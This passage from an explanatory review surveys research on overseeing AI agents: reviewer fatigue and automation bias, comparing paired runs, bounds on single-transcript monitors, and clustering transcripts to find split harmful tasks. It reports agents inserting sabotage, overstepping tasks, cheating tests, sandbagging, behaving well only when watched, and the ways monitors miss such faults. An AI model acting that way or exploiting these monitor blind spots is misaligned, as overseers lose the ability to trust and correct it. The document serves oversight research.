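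These percentages depend heavily on which defects the researchers chose, as the spread between tasks shows. The participants also encountered faults in two-thirds of their tasks, which should have kept them more suspicious than a reviewer whose agent is nearly always right. But one participant said that the tasks felt low stakes and that more serious work would get more checking.

### Clearer summaries of an agent's work

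*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research study, tested whether people catch more errors when they can see more easily what an agent has done. Twelve people judged the finished answers of an agent that looks things up on the web, using three kinds of summary. They caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the ranking is tentative. But people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart easily makes a process look reasonable without showing whether the agent carried out each step properly.

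The researchers then built the list of requirements into a new interface, with links to the relevant parts of the transcript. Another 12 people each judged four answers with the old interface and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which is two more correct judgements out of 48.

Even that small gain came from rejecting fewer correct answers, not from catching more errors. The published accuracy and confidence averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each interface. They rejected two correct answers with the old interface and none with the new one. With the new interface, they found errors faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271, but they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer (4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6).

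The new interface showed a green tick for every requirement the agent claimed to have met, even if it had not, which may explain the misplaced confidence. The average time per answer, correct or incorrect, fell from 233 to 221 seconds, so a reviewer could check only about 5% more answers an hour.

Transcripts often contain the evidence a reviewer needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, something in the transcript contradicted the error before the run failed. The typical fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and its visible symptom appeared much later, so a reviewer who looks only at the last few steps will usually miss the original fault.

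### Automation bias and approval fatigue

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated result without checking it independently. Much of the evidence for it predates AI agents. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automating routine work leaves operators with less of the experience they need when the automation fails, and Dissanayake and colleagues cite later research in which reliable automation led people to monitor it less. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply these findings to agents and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They support this mainly with research on older automation and other AI tools, along with users' accounts of their experience. They don't test it on people overseeing agents.

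*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites more direct evidence from an experiment with over 100 developers. When a coding agent inserted sabotage into its work, 94% of the developers failed to detect it. Even when a monitor displayed a warning, 56% accepted the malicious code. The experimenters attributed 67% of the failures to minimal review of the code and only 11% to trust built up through routine use. Many people seem to stop checking even without first seeing a long run of good results.

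Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. *Approval fatigue* is a loss of attention caused by repeated requests of this kind. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) paid less attention as the requests became familiar. Another had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents.

Many users avoid approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had told the agent to go ahead without asking. In 31, the request gave too little information to judge. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. Quick approval of such a request may have little to do with fatigue, since reading it slowly wouldn't help.

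Fewer requests don't guarantee better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some participants wrote rules in advance about what an agent could do and when it had to ask. They then saw fewer requests for actions that overstepped the agent's task, but approved a larger share of them. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead, participants had personally approved 133. The study doesn't isolate the effect of fatigue, because the rules changed which requests people saw as well as how many.

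*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource that each request uses up. In its model, performance improves up to a point and then declines, forming an inverted U. The invented numbers below show how that can happen. An agent attempts ten harmful actions a day, and a filter sends the riskiest-looking actions to a reviewer who becomes less accurate with each request.

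| Requests a day | Harmful actions among them | Reviewer's hit rate | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 90% | 5.4 |
| 60 | 8 | 70% | 5.6 |
| 120 | 9 | 40% | 3.6 |

When the requests double from 60 to 120, the filter catches one more harmful action but lets more through overall. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with harmless requests. Turan has no data from human reviewers, so nobody knows where the peak would be or how steeply accuracy falls after it.

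*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides the best long-term record of real reviewers. It followed 400 people who reviewed changes that coding agents proposed to public software projects in 2025. Reviewers approved 28% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42% in the last tenth, and their comments per review fell by 22%. Meanwhile, the approval rate for human-written changes in the same projects fell from 38% in January to 29% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

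Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than a reasonable growth in trust, because comments fell most among the reviewers whose approvals rose most. But better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments. All four main agents received updates during the period, and the study did not measure the quality of their code. If the share of faulty changes had dropped from 72% to 58%, a perfect reviewer's approvals would have risen by exactly the observed amount.

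The typical change also waited 13.5 hours for review in the later half of a reviewer's record, up from 3.9 hours in the earlier half. A growing backlog could cause this, which would make it an effect of load. However, the wait runs from a change's submission to its review, and the reviewer probably spent most of that time on other things.

### Several agents at once

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers and researchers at Microsoft who regularly run several coding agents in parallel. Eight usually ran three at a time. The most each person had run at once ranged from three to eight, apart from one who handed small jobs to 20 agents in the cloud. The participants most consistently missed errors and requests for clarification. Sometimes they returned to an agent and found that it had been waiting for an answer. Cummings and Mitchell's aircraft operators had the same problem.

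The team then built a tool that plans the work, keeps a log and shows which agents need attention. Sixteen developers worked on two sets of six small programming jobs, one with the tool and one without, with 20 minutes for each set. With the tool, the average peak number of agents they ran at once rose from 2.3 to 3.3, and they completed 63% more jobs per minute. Their sense of control did not improve significantly.

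Nobody had to review the code in either condition, so these figures, like fan-out, don't measure how many errors people missed. But developers with the tool finished a job about every 2.2 minutes, while Dissanayake and colleagues' participants needed almost 11 minutes for a task in which they found and fixed a silent defect. The tasks were different, but carefully reviewing every job would clearly have slowed the developers down a great deal.

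Reading speed also limits how many agents one person can review. Long and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that a single user task leads to about 12 actions and 3,200 words from its Claude model. An average adult, reading 238 words a minute, would need more than 13 minutes to read that, and so could keep up with four or five tasks an hour. Three agents that each finish a task every ten minutes would complete 18 an hour. The reviewer could read only about a quarter of their output, even without stopping to think about it or test anything. Checking adds further work. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI help increased the workload of people trying to understand code, because they had to manage and verify the AI's explanations as well as read the code.

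In their first study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 people supervise three web tasks at once. The result was wrong in one of nine finished attempts to add a pizza to a shopping basket, five of ten to collect tuna recipes, and ten of 12 to compare ticket prices at an aquarium. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three got the right answer. The study had no comparison group supervising one task at a time, so it doesn't show how much supervising three at once contributed to these errors.

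No published study seems to have varied the number of AI agents per person and counted the errors people miss, so the span of control for this kind of work is unknown. Developers who tried Long and colleagues' tool thought they could comfortably supervise four agents with it and two or three without it. These estimates are opinion, like Davenport's figure of fewer than ten, and nobody tested whether the developers could catch more faults with the tool. A proper experiment, modeled on the telemetry trial, would randomly assign people to one, three or six agents, put the same silent defects in the agents' work and give everyone the same amount of time.

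### Learning from one agent to judge the next

Reviewing several agents built on one model might teach a reviewer which mistakes to look for, or one agent's good work might make the reviewer trust the rest too readily. No study has compared how people review agents built on one model with how they review agents built on different models, but a few results are relevant.

Trust seems to carry over between agents. Among reviewers who had worked with at least two agents, Yu and colleagues found that approval rates rose by 9 to 10 percentage points for each of Copilot, Devin and Codex. If the reviewers had been responding only to improvements in one agent, the increases should have differed more. Approval rates for a fourth agent, Cursor, fell, but that figure comes from only ten reviewers. The agents are different products, though they may run on the same models.

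There is less sign that people learn to recognise typical mistakes. Dissanayake and colleagues found that experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to how many silent defects people fixed. A visible failure may have made people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The 11 defects came from only six people's sessions, so the difference could partly be chance. If the effect is real, it is a problem for anyone reviewing a large group of good agents, because most faults will come straight after correct work.

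The experiment could also have tested directly whether encountering a defect once helps people catch it again. The machine-status program and the waiting-list program had nearly the same silent defect, since both kept the first record in a list when they should have compared times. The two tasks were in different rounds, so some participants could have encountered the defect twice. The paper doesn't report whether those people did better the second time.

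### Planted errors and rotation

Mitchell and colleagues suggest hiding known errors in agents' work to see whether reviewers catch them. A reviewer who misses too many could take a break, switch to other work or get more training. Mitchell and colleagues give no results from trying this with people who oversee AI agents.

The closest evidence is again from Dissanayake and colleagues, who told participants after the first three tasks which of their solutions had failed. The share of silent defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round, but they recognised defects more often. Their confidence hardly changed. Everyone got the feedback, so practice could account for some of the improvement. One participant said that failing a task led them to suspect "a trap in the questions". The paper gives no false-alarm rate, which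 would show whether people had become more discerning or only more suspicious.

Planted errors can also be used to measure a reviewer's hit rate, but a precise estimate takes many of them. If a reviewer catches 4 out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is roughly 17% to 69%. With 40 out of 100, it is still 31% to 50%. The kind of error planted matters at least as much as the number. A company that planted only mistakes like the missing refunds might conclude that its reviewers catch 75% of defects, even though they would catch only 8% of mistakes like the merged classes.

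Planting errors also changes the reviewers' job. Adding 40 planted errors to a batch of 1,000 outputs that contains 10 real faults raises the share of faulty work from 1% to almost 5%. People tend to miss more when problems are very rare, so the higher share may keep reviewers alert, but the measured hit rate may not last once the planting stops. Reviewers could also learn to recognise the planted errors. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such measures can become targets in themselves and amount to workplace surveillance.

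Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers so that no one person reviews too large a share of agents' changes, but they haven't tested this. Rotation should help if long experience makes reviewers careless. If approvals rose because the agents improved, rotation would replace people who know the project with people who don't, for no benefit. Moving reviewers between agents looks less promising, because the reviewers in their data became more approving of most agents at about the same rate.

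Another approach is to ask for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares several ways to do this. A user can approve a whole plan at once, or allow a type of action permanently, which reduces fatigue but gradually widens what the agent may do unchecked. The only method claimed to offer both low fatigue and high security is to have software judge the risk of each action and send only the risky ones to a person. No commercial product used this method at the time of the comparison. As with Waymo's cars, a person would never see the problems that the software failed to recognise.

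## Comparing two related runs to see what one cannot show

Some faults look like normal work. Suppose a customer asks a company's assistant for the delivery address in their account, and the assistant replies with a correctly formatted address that belongs to somebody else. Without the customer's record, an overseer can't tell this transcript from a correct one. But the overseer could run the same request again after changing the data in the other customers' accounts. If the second reply contains a different address, the first address probably came from one of those accounts.

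In the cases so far, each extra agent took up some of the overseer's attention, even when watching it also helped the overseer understand the others. In this case, the overseer can't see the fault without a second run.

### Faults that exist only as a difference between runs

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a meeting-scheduling assistant that is allowed to tell outsiders when its user is free, but not why the user is busy at other times. In one run, the user has an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In a second run, identical except that the meeting is a confidential interview, the assistant offers slot 11. Both slots are free in both runs, so either offer is fine by itself. Only a comparison of the two runs suggests that the confidential reason affected the offer.

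A single run also can't show whether a model changes its behaviour when observed. A model that follows the rules only when it believes somebody is watching can produce the same transcript as an honest model. Similarly, a low test score could mean that a model lacks an ability or that it is *sandbagging* (doing badly on purpose). To distinguish these cases, the overseer has to compare runs that differ only in what the model believes about being watched or tested. Computer scientists use the term *2-safety hyperproperty* for a rule whose violation takes two runs to demonstrate.

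One complete transcript can reveal some faults that no single action reveals. In 22 of 60 runs in another of Pandey and colleagues' tests, a calendar agent disclosed more in total than its user had agreed to, although each disclosure was acceptable by itself. A guard that judged each action separately hardly helped, but one that kept a running total prevented every case.

Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that reads one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will catch none of the faults that need two runs to show. In the calendar example, the rule is that two runs with the same free slots must lead to the same offer. One run can't break this rule by itself, so any flag on a single run would be a false alarm. Real monitors do raise false alarms, and the proof doesn't show how well they could catch these faults.

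### Xu's bound on reading one transcript

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives a limit that allows for false alarms. It uses *balanced accuracy*, the average of the hit rate and the share of harmless items that the monitor approves:

balanced accuracy = 1/2 + (hit rate − false-alarm rate)/2.

The limit depends on how far the transcripts of clean and faulty runs differ. For any set of transcripts, a faulty run has some probability of producing one in the set, and so does a clean run. The *total variation distance*, or TV, is the largest gap between those two probabilities for any possible set. The transcripts that a monitor flags are one such set, and the gap for that set is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. This difference can't exceed TV, so

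balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + TV/2.

At TV = 0, clean and faulty runs produce the same transcripts equally often, so no monitor can exceed 50% accuracy. A monitor that catches 90% of the faults also flags 90% of the clean runs. At TV = 1, no transcript could come from both kinds of run, so perfect accuracy is possible. If half of all leaks are obvious and the other half are invisible, TV is 0.5 and the maximum accuracy is 75%. A monitor can reach this by catching every obvious leak without any false alarms.

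The inequality is a standard result in statistics. The limit it sets doesn't depend on how capable the monitor is, but more information in the transcript can raise it. For example, if a model writes in its reasoning that it suspects a test, its behaviour under observation becomes easier to detect from one run. Xu's main contribution is to measure how far real monitors fall below the limit.

### Nine models and a second run

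Xu had to know TV exactly, so Xu randomized which replies were leaks. The test covered 40 types of personal data, each with four equally plausible values. For each case, Xu drew two values at random and chose one, with equal probability, as the customer's. A clean reply gave the customer's value and a leak gave the other, so TV was 0. Xu could then raise TV by taking some leaked values from the wrong type of data, such as "O+", a blood group, given as a delivery address. When all the leaks were like this, TV was 1.

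In an earlier version with handwritten values, the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could beat chance by picking that value, without understanding leaks. Two language models had approved all 40 cases despite this flaw.

Xu tested nine models as monitors. At TV = 0, where no monitor can beat chance, they scored at about chance. At TV = 1, they averaged only 60.9% and the best reached 70%, while a 20-line program that checked whether each value was on the list for the requested type scored 100%.

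Most of this shortfall came from the instructions, which had the models judge only whether the session was safe to release. When Xu told seven of the models to check that the value was the right kind, their average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. The same instruction made no difference at TV = 0. All the models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones might well detect an address of "O+" without that instruction.

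Xu then kept TV at 0 and varied what the monitors saw. Some monitors also received a rule for comparing two runs: block the reply if the value differed and approve it if the value was the same.

| What the monitor had | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4%, with an imagined second run |
| Two real runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One run and the customer's true value | 68.2% | 100% |

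The last row covers six of the models. Imagining a second run was useless because the models had no way to know what it would contain. The value they imagined matched the real one 1.2% of the time, while random guesses would have matched 25%. Usually they repeated the value they had already seen.

Newer models have the same limitation. Pandey and colleagues gave nine models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, ten versions of the calendar example three times each. When the models judged one run action by action, eight never blocked anything, and the ninth blocked an action in 3 of its 30 trials. When they saw both runs, eight flagged all 30 pairs and Llama 4 Maverick flagged 17. The test did not measure false alarms on harmless pairs, so a model that flagged any pair that differed would have scored perfectly.

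In both experiments, a second related run improved accuracy even though it gave the monitor more to read. The improvement is less reliable for other faults and longer transcripts. Xu also tested *sycophancy*, the habit of agreeing with whatever view the user expresses, by reversing the user's view in the second run. With two runs and the rule, accuracy averaged 83.9%, but one model stayed at 50%. When Xu lengthened the leak transcripts from 2 turns to 64, two of seven models lost up to 39 points, while the others held steady or improved.

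### What to compare

A reply can leak data in more than one place. For example, an assistant might give the right address but also mention someone else's subscription. Xu tested a narrow comparison of only the requested value and a broad one that flagged any difference between the replies.

| | Caught leaks in the requested value | Caught leaks elsewhere | Flagged clean sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
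| Narrow comparison | 99.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Broad comparison | 100% | 90.4% | 75.7% |

The narrow comparison would raise 900 false alarms in 100,000 clean sessions, but it missed 98.6% of the leaks elsewhere. The broad one caught most of those leaks, but it would raise about 75,700 false alarms in the same number of clean sessions, more than most review budgets could cover.

The broad comparison raises so many false alarms because language models rarely word an answer the same way twice. Suppose a reply has ten parts, and each has an independent 10% chance of changing harmlessly between runs. A monitor that compares one part has a false-alarm rate of 10%. A monitor that compares all ten has a rate of 65%, because the chance that no part changes is 0.9 to the tenth power, or 35%. Comparing meanings instead of wording helps because meanings change less often. One of Xu's models, GPT-4o, seems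 to have done something like this when it did not apply the broad rule literally. It flagged only 6% of clean sessions, but it caught only 40% of the leaks elsewhere.

Pandey and colleagues encountered the problem when they audited Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the calendar task. Their first analysis found statistically significant evidence that confidential reasons were affecting its replies. But in the raw replies, the model had offered the same slots in both conditions, and the apparent leak came from a difference in phrasing. They found no real leaks in 80 trials.

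Even a difference in the right place may be due to chance. An assistant that picks a free slot at random will sometimes offer slot 10 in one run and slot 11 in the next without using confidential information. The overseer needs enough runs to show that the choice depends on that information. Xu proves that the number of runs needed grows with 1/ε², where ε measures the difference in behaviour. A model that breaks a rule 1 percentage point more often when nobody is watching takes roughly 100 times as many runs to catch as one that breaks it 10 points more often.

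Rerunning a request for an address is easy, but an agent that sends emails or deletes files needs a safe copy of its environment for the second run. If the agent can recognise the copy, it may behave well only there.

### Relative performance evaluation

Economists developed an older form of this idea for employers, who can see a worker's results but not how hard the worker tried. A bad year for one salesperson could mean laziness or a recession. If a colleague in the same market also had a bad year, a recession becomes more likely. Economists call this method *relative performance evaluation*, and *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1982) shows when it is valuable. The 1981 working paper that preceded it concludes that comparing workers is useful only for the information it provides, and that competition between them has no value in itself.

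The same reasoning applies to AI agents. Suppose two agents do similar tasks on one server. If the first takes longer than usual, it may be doing extra work that nobody asked for, or the server may be slow. Let the random variation in each agent's time have variance σ², and let the correlation between the two be ρ. If the second agent is working normally, any delay in its work is noise, and the best estimate of the noise in the first agent's time is ρ times that delay. Subtracting this estimate leaves a variance of

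σ² − ρ²σ² = σ²(1 − ρ²).

With ρ = 0.8, subtracting 0.8 times the second agent's delay leaves 1 − 0.64 = 36% of the original variance, and the standard deviation falls to 60%. Subtracting the full delay leaves a variance of 2σ²(1 − ρ), which is 40% of the original here. When ρ is below 0.5, that variance is larger than the original, so comparing agents that have little in common can add noise.

Further comparisons add much less than the first. According to a formula in DeMarzo and Kaniel (2018), *Relative Pay for Non-Relative Performance*, ten comparison agents with the same correlation would leave about 22% of the variance, and adding more could never reduce it below 20%. An overseer can therefore get most of the benefit without watching many more agents.

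Comparison can also change how the agents behave. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström warns that comparing people who work together can damage their cooperation or encourage them to collude. For example, if two workers collude by both slowing down, each looks normal compared with the other.

### Faults that comparison cancels

The variance formula assumes that the second agent is working normally. If both agents are doing the same unauthorised work, the overseer will attribute most of the extra time to a slow server and subtract it.

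Suppose the extra work adds two standard deviations to an agent's time and the correlation between the two agents' times is again 0.8. Watching one agent alone gives a d′ of 2. Comparing it with a normal agent reduces the noise to 0.6 standard deviations, so d′ rises to 2/0.6 = 3.3. If the second agent has the same fault, the comparison also subtracts 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 standard deviations of the extra time, which leaves 0.4 and lowers d′ to 0.4/0.6 = 0.67.

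| How the overseer judges the faulty agent | d′ | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 2.0 | 37% |
| Compared with a normal agent | 3.3 | 84% |
| Compared with an agent that has the same fault | 0.67 | 5% |

Comparing two agents more than doubles the hit rate when they share noise but not faults, but it works far worse than looking at one agent alone when they share both. Copies of one model on the same task are likely to share both, so the overseer should also monitor each agent's uncorrected time, even though this adds some false alarms.

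Comparing two runs can also miss a leak when both leak the same value. In one of Xu's tests, each faulty run leaked one of four values at random. Two runs matched 25% of the time, which hid the fault, but four runs all matched only about 1.6% of the time. Repetition works here because the leaked value varies. If a fault returned the same wrong address every time, repeating the request would never reveal a difference.

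Language models do repeat some of their mistakes in this way. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested a method that asks a model the same question 15 times and treats disagreement among the answers as a sign of error. They measured how often it rated a wrong answer as more suspicious than a correct one, where guessing would give 50%. The rate was 82% to 92% for errors that varied between attempts and 36% to 54% for errors that the model repeated every time.

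The low scores are almost inevitable, because Tan and colleagues selected those errors for their consistency. More worryingly, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between runs but about as many consistent ones, so comparing runs missed a growing share of the remaining errors. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found a similar effect when models reasoned before answering. In all ten comparisons, reasoning made two independent wrong answers from the same model more likely to match. Both studies used questions with known answers, and long agent tasks offer more ways for two runs to differ. A second run on a different model can help when the two models make different mistakes.

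### What a clean reference run changes

If two runs of unknown quality differ, the overseer still has to work out which one is wrong, and even if they agree, both may be wrong. An already verified reference run solves both problems if it used the same input under similar conditions. In Xu's experiment, a record of the customer's true value served the same purpose and raised the comparison rule's accuracy from 90% to 100%.

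Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, tested clean reference runs on more complicated work. They introduced ten types of technical fault into five multi-agent applications, including one that writes a book. Language models then read the transcripts and listed up to three likely faults. When they had only the faulty run to read, the strongest model put the right fault first 24.8% of the time.

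The researchers then also gave some smaller models a clean run of the same input. The share of cases in which the largest of these, Qwen3-14B, listed the right fault rose by 55 percentage points when a tool had returned far too much text and by 35 points when a tool was slow. The length of an output and the delay before it are hard to judge without knowing what is normal. Across all the faults, the gain was 10.7 points for this model but only 3.9 for the smallest, so a monitor needs some ability to use the clean run.

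The clean run did not help when a safety check had wrongly let a request through, because the check in the clean run also reported a pass and the two looked the same. Models did 5 to 15 points worse at recognising corrupted tool results, which were plausible enough that comparing the two texts gave no consistent clue. For these faults, the overseer needs to know what the policy requires or what the correct result is, which a normal run may not show.

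A reference run can also greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed in a large fleet. Comparing every pair among 200 agents on the same task takes 19,900 comparisons, while comparing each agent with one verified run takes 200. But if the person who verified that run overlooked a fault, the fault will count as normal in all 200 comparisons.

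## A language model reading many agents' transcripts together

A clean reference run helps only when the overseer knows which transcripts to compare with it, and often nobody knows in advance which transcripts are related. Suppose somebody splits a harmful task across six conversations that each look harmless alone, and a company stores them among hundreds of others. A monitor that reads one conversation at a time can't exceed Xu's limit for a single transcript. To do better, a monitor has to find the six and consider them together.

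The simplest method is to put every transcript in one prompt. Many language models accept very long prompts, but their judgements change as the prompt gets longer and holds more items. Two systems from 2026, one for stored transcripts and one for live traffic, instead group similar transcripts first and then point a model to the suspicious groups.

### Longer inputs

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and found that they became less reliable as the number of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) in their input grew, even on simple tasks. Chroma benefits from this result because it sells a database that lets models read less text, but tests of monitors also suggest that longer inputs make models less reliable.

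*Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of an agent that reads a user's emails, works out what she owes her friends and pays them. In the harmful versions the agent broke a rule, for example by paying an address that didn't match the one in the user's request. The researchers lengthened many of the transcripts with irrelevant searches and had seven Claude models rate them for suspicion from 1 to 5. On shorter transcripts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the harmful versions higher scores on average. Above 50,000 tokens the gap almost disappeared, partly because the model began to rate harmless transcripts as suspicious. Changing the score at which a transcript is flagged wouldn't solve this, because the scores for harmful and harmless transcripts barely differ at that length.

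A two-step method restored most of the gap. One model read the whole transcript and listed the relevant facts, and a second model judged only the list. For most kinds of violation, harmful transcripts then scored over 1.5 points higher than harmless ones, even in transcripts longer than 50,000 tokens. But the researchers told the first model what to look for, using separate instructions for each of the four kinds of violation. That may account for some of the improvement, since Xu's monitors also did much better when told what to check. The weakest model, Claude Haiku 3.5, gained little on the harder kinds of violation.

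Longer transcripts are also harder to judge even when nobody has padded them. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests how well models can tell good steps from bad ones in an agent's work. On the longest quarter of runs, accuracy fell by 4 to 13 percentage points for judging individual steps and by 11 to 22 points for finding the first error. Longer runs may come from harder tasks, so length may not be the whole cause.

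### Many items in one prompt

These tests lengthened a single transcript. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, measured the effect of putting many separate items in one prompt. They had language models judge 2,000 social-media comments for harm in random batches of 25, then reshuffled the comments into new random batches and repeated the test. They did the same with students' short answers and Yelp reviews.

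For five small models, the new batches changed 11% to 22% of the decisions about comments and students' answers. Trivial edits, such as rewording the instructions, changed at most 8.4%. Four larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters, changed 6% to 15% of their decisions. Decisions about clear-cut items changed less often, and the small models changed only 3% to 4% of their decisions about whether a review was favourable.

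Overall accuracy hardly moved, so an ordinary accuracy test could easily miss the problem. Suppose a model gets 250 of 1,000 items wrong, then gets 250 wrong again when the same items are batched differently, but only 175 items are wrong both times. Its accuracy is 75% in each case, but 150 of its decisions have changed, 75 from wrong to right and 75 from right to wrong.

Even a slight batch effect on the scores can change decisions, because it pushes borderline items across the threshold. In Xie and Alanwar's statistical model, if the batch accounts for 1% of the variance in scores and the threshold is at the median, placing the same items in new batches changes 4.5% of decisions. If the batch accounts for 10%, it changes 14.4%. The number of changes grows roughly with the square root of the batch's share of the variance, so cutting that share by three-quarters would only halve them.

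Batching also made some models flag less often. Gemma-4 flagged 49% of comments when it judged them one at a time and 31% in batches, but it ranked the comments about as well either way. A common measure of ranking ability is *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, where guessing gives 0.5. Gemma-4's AUROC was 0.827 on single comments and 0.835 in batches. For this model, batching had the same effect as a stricter threshold, so an operator who set the threshold using single comments would miss many more harmful comments after switching to batches.

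A majority vote over nine orderings of each batch requires nine times as much computation and, in the small models, still left 52% to 60% of the changed decisions in place. Xie and Alanwar recommend judging ambiguous items one at a time. Much of the extra computation comes from processing the same instructions repeatedly, which a provider can avoid by storing the result of the first pass.

The batches were random, so the experiment tested load but not whether related items help each other. Comments are also much shorter than agents' transcripts. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) varied the number of questions instead, by having a model judge one answer against several criteria at once, which lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. The smaller of its two models also became more lenient, while the larger one changed much less.

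### How Meerkat searches stored transcripts

Dividing a large collection into smaller prompts would limit both problems, but it could separate related transcripts. If an overseer split 600 transcripts at random into five groups of 120, six related ones would all land in the same group only about 3 times in 10,000. The overseer therefore needs some idea of which transcripts are related before dividing them.

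Meerkat, which Stein, Brown and colleagues (2026) describe in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, works in four steps:

1. It represents each transcript as an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together.
2. It clusters the embeddings into groups, with smaller groups inside larger ones.
3. An AI agent receives the transcripts, the groups and a rule in plain language, such as a ban on passing tests by cheating. It scans the collection broadly, picks out suspicious groups, reads some of their transcripts closely and compares them with ordinary ones.
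4. It scores each transcript from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to belong to a set that breaks the rule, and gives a verdict on the whole collection.

Meerkat uses the groups only to guide the search, and its agent can score two transcripts in the same group differently. In the alert-grouping systems that security teams use, one verdict can apply to a whole group.

### Dilution by harmless transcripts

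Stein and colleagues tested Meerkat on collections that each contained six transcripts from one harmful campaign involving either cyberattacks or biology. The smaller collections had about 20 harmless transcripts for each harmful one, and the larger ones had about 100.

They measured the results by *average precision*, which is calculated from a list of the transcripts sorted from most to least suspicious. For each harmful transcript, one finds the share of transcripts up to and including it that are harmful, then averages those shares. If three transcripts are harmful and they come first, second and tenth, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/10)/3 = 0.77. A perfect order gives 1, and a random order gives roughly the share of all transcripts that are harmful, which was about 0.05 in the smaller collections and 0.01 in the larger ones.

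In the table below, the first figure in each cell is for the smaller collections and the second is for the larger ones. The "unaided agent" had no clusters to guide it. The last column is for a monitor that scored each transcript separately and then adjusted each score using the scores of similar transcripts.

| Topic and model | Meerkat | Unaided agent | One transcript at a time | Adjusted for similar transcripts |
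|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, Qwen3.5 | 0.84 → 0.10 | 0.63 → 0.46 | 0.13 → 0.01 | 0.24 → 0.08 |
| Cyberattacks, GPT-5.4-mini | 0.45 → 0.30 | 0.84 → 0.14 | 0.20 → not reported | 0.33 → 0.05 |
| Biology, Qwen3.5 | 0.59 → 0.14 | 0.57 → 0.14 | 0.05 → 0.01 | 0.18 → 0.04 |
| Biology, GPT-5.4-mini | 0.10 → 0.02 | 0.05 → 0.01 | not reported | 0.25 → 0.02 |

Every method got worse in the larger collections. Meerkat had the highest average precision in only four of these eight comparisons, although Stein and colleagues describe it as the best method in all their settings. The unaided agent easily beat Meerkat in two comparisons, and the monitor that adjusted its scores beat it in the other two.

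Part of the decline occurs because average precision falls when harmful transcripts become rarer, even if the monitor ranks them just as well. AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so it can separate this effect from worse ranking. With GPT-5.4-mini on cyberattacks, Meerkat's AUROC fell only from 0.92 to 0.85, which suggests that the lower base rate explains much of the decline in average precision. With Qwen3.5 it fell from 0.97 to 0.54, only slightly better than guessing, so the search itself had largely failed.

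Every collection contained six harmful transcripts, so the larger collections had both more to read and a smaller share of harmful transcripts. A company whose fleet of agents grew fivefold would probably also have more harmful campaigns to find. The experiment would need collections with 30 harmful transcripts among 600 to show how much the extra reading alone reduces accuracy.

The monitor in the last column gives better evidence about relatedness because Stein and colleagues tested it with and without information about similarity. In the larger cyberattack collections, the original scores had an AUROC of 0.57. Combining them statistically without similarity information gave 0.54. Adding that information raised the AUROC to 0.75, because transcripts from the same campaign tended to form small, close groups. All three tests used collections of the same size, so load can't explain the gain.

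### Faults visible in one transcript

Relatedness matters less when one transcript contains all the evidence. In another experiment, coding agents had been given tasks with tests they could pass only by cheating. Stein and colleagues mixed a few transcripts of cheating into collections of 10 to 100, and most methods held fairly steady as the collections grew. With Qwen3.5, Meerkat's average precision rose from 0.82 in collections of 10 to 0.89 in collections of 100, while the monitor that read one transcript at a time rose from 0.64 to 0.79. With GPT-5.4-mini, both declined somewhat, Meerkat to 0.73 and the other monitor to 0.70.

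The unaided agent did much worse, though collection size doesn't fully explain its failures. With Qwen3.5, its average precision fell from 0.53 to 0.42. With GPT-5.4-mini, it did no better than random ordering in collections of 10 and 25, but reached 0.50 in collections of 100.

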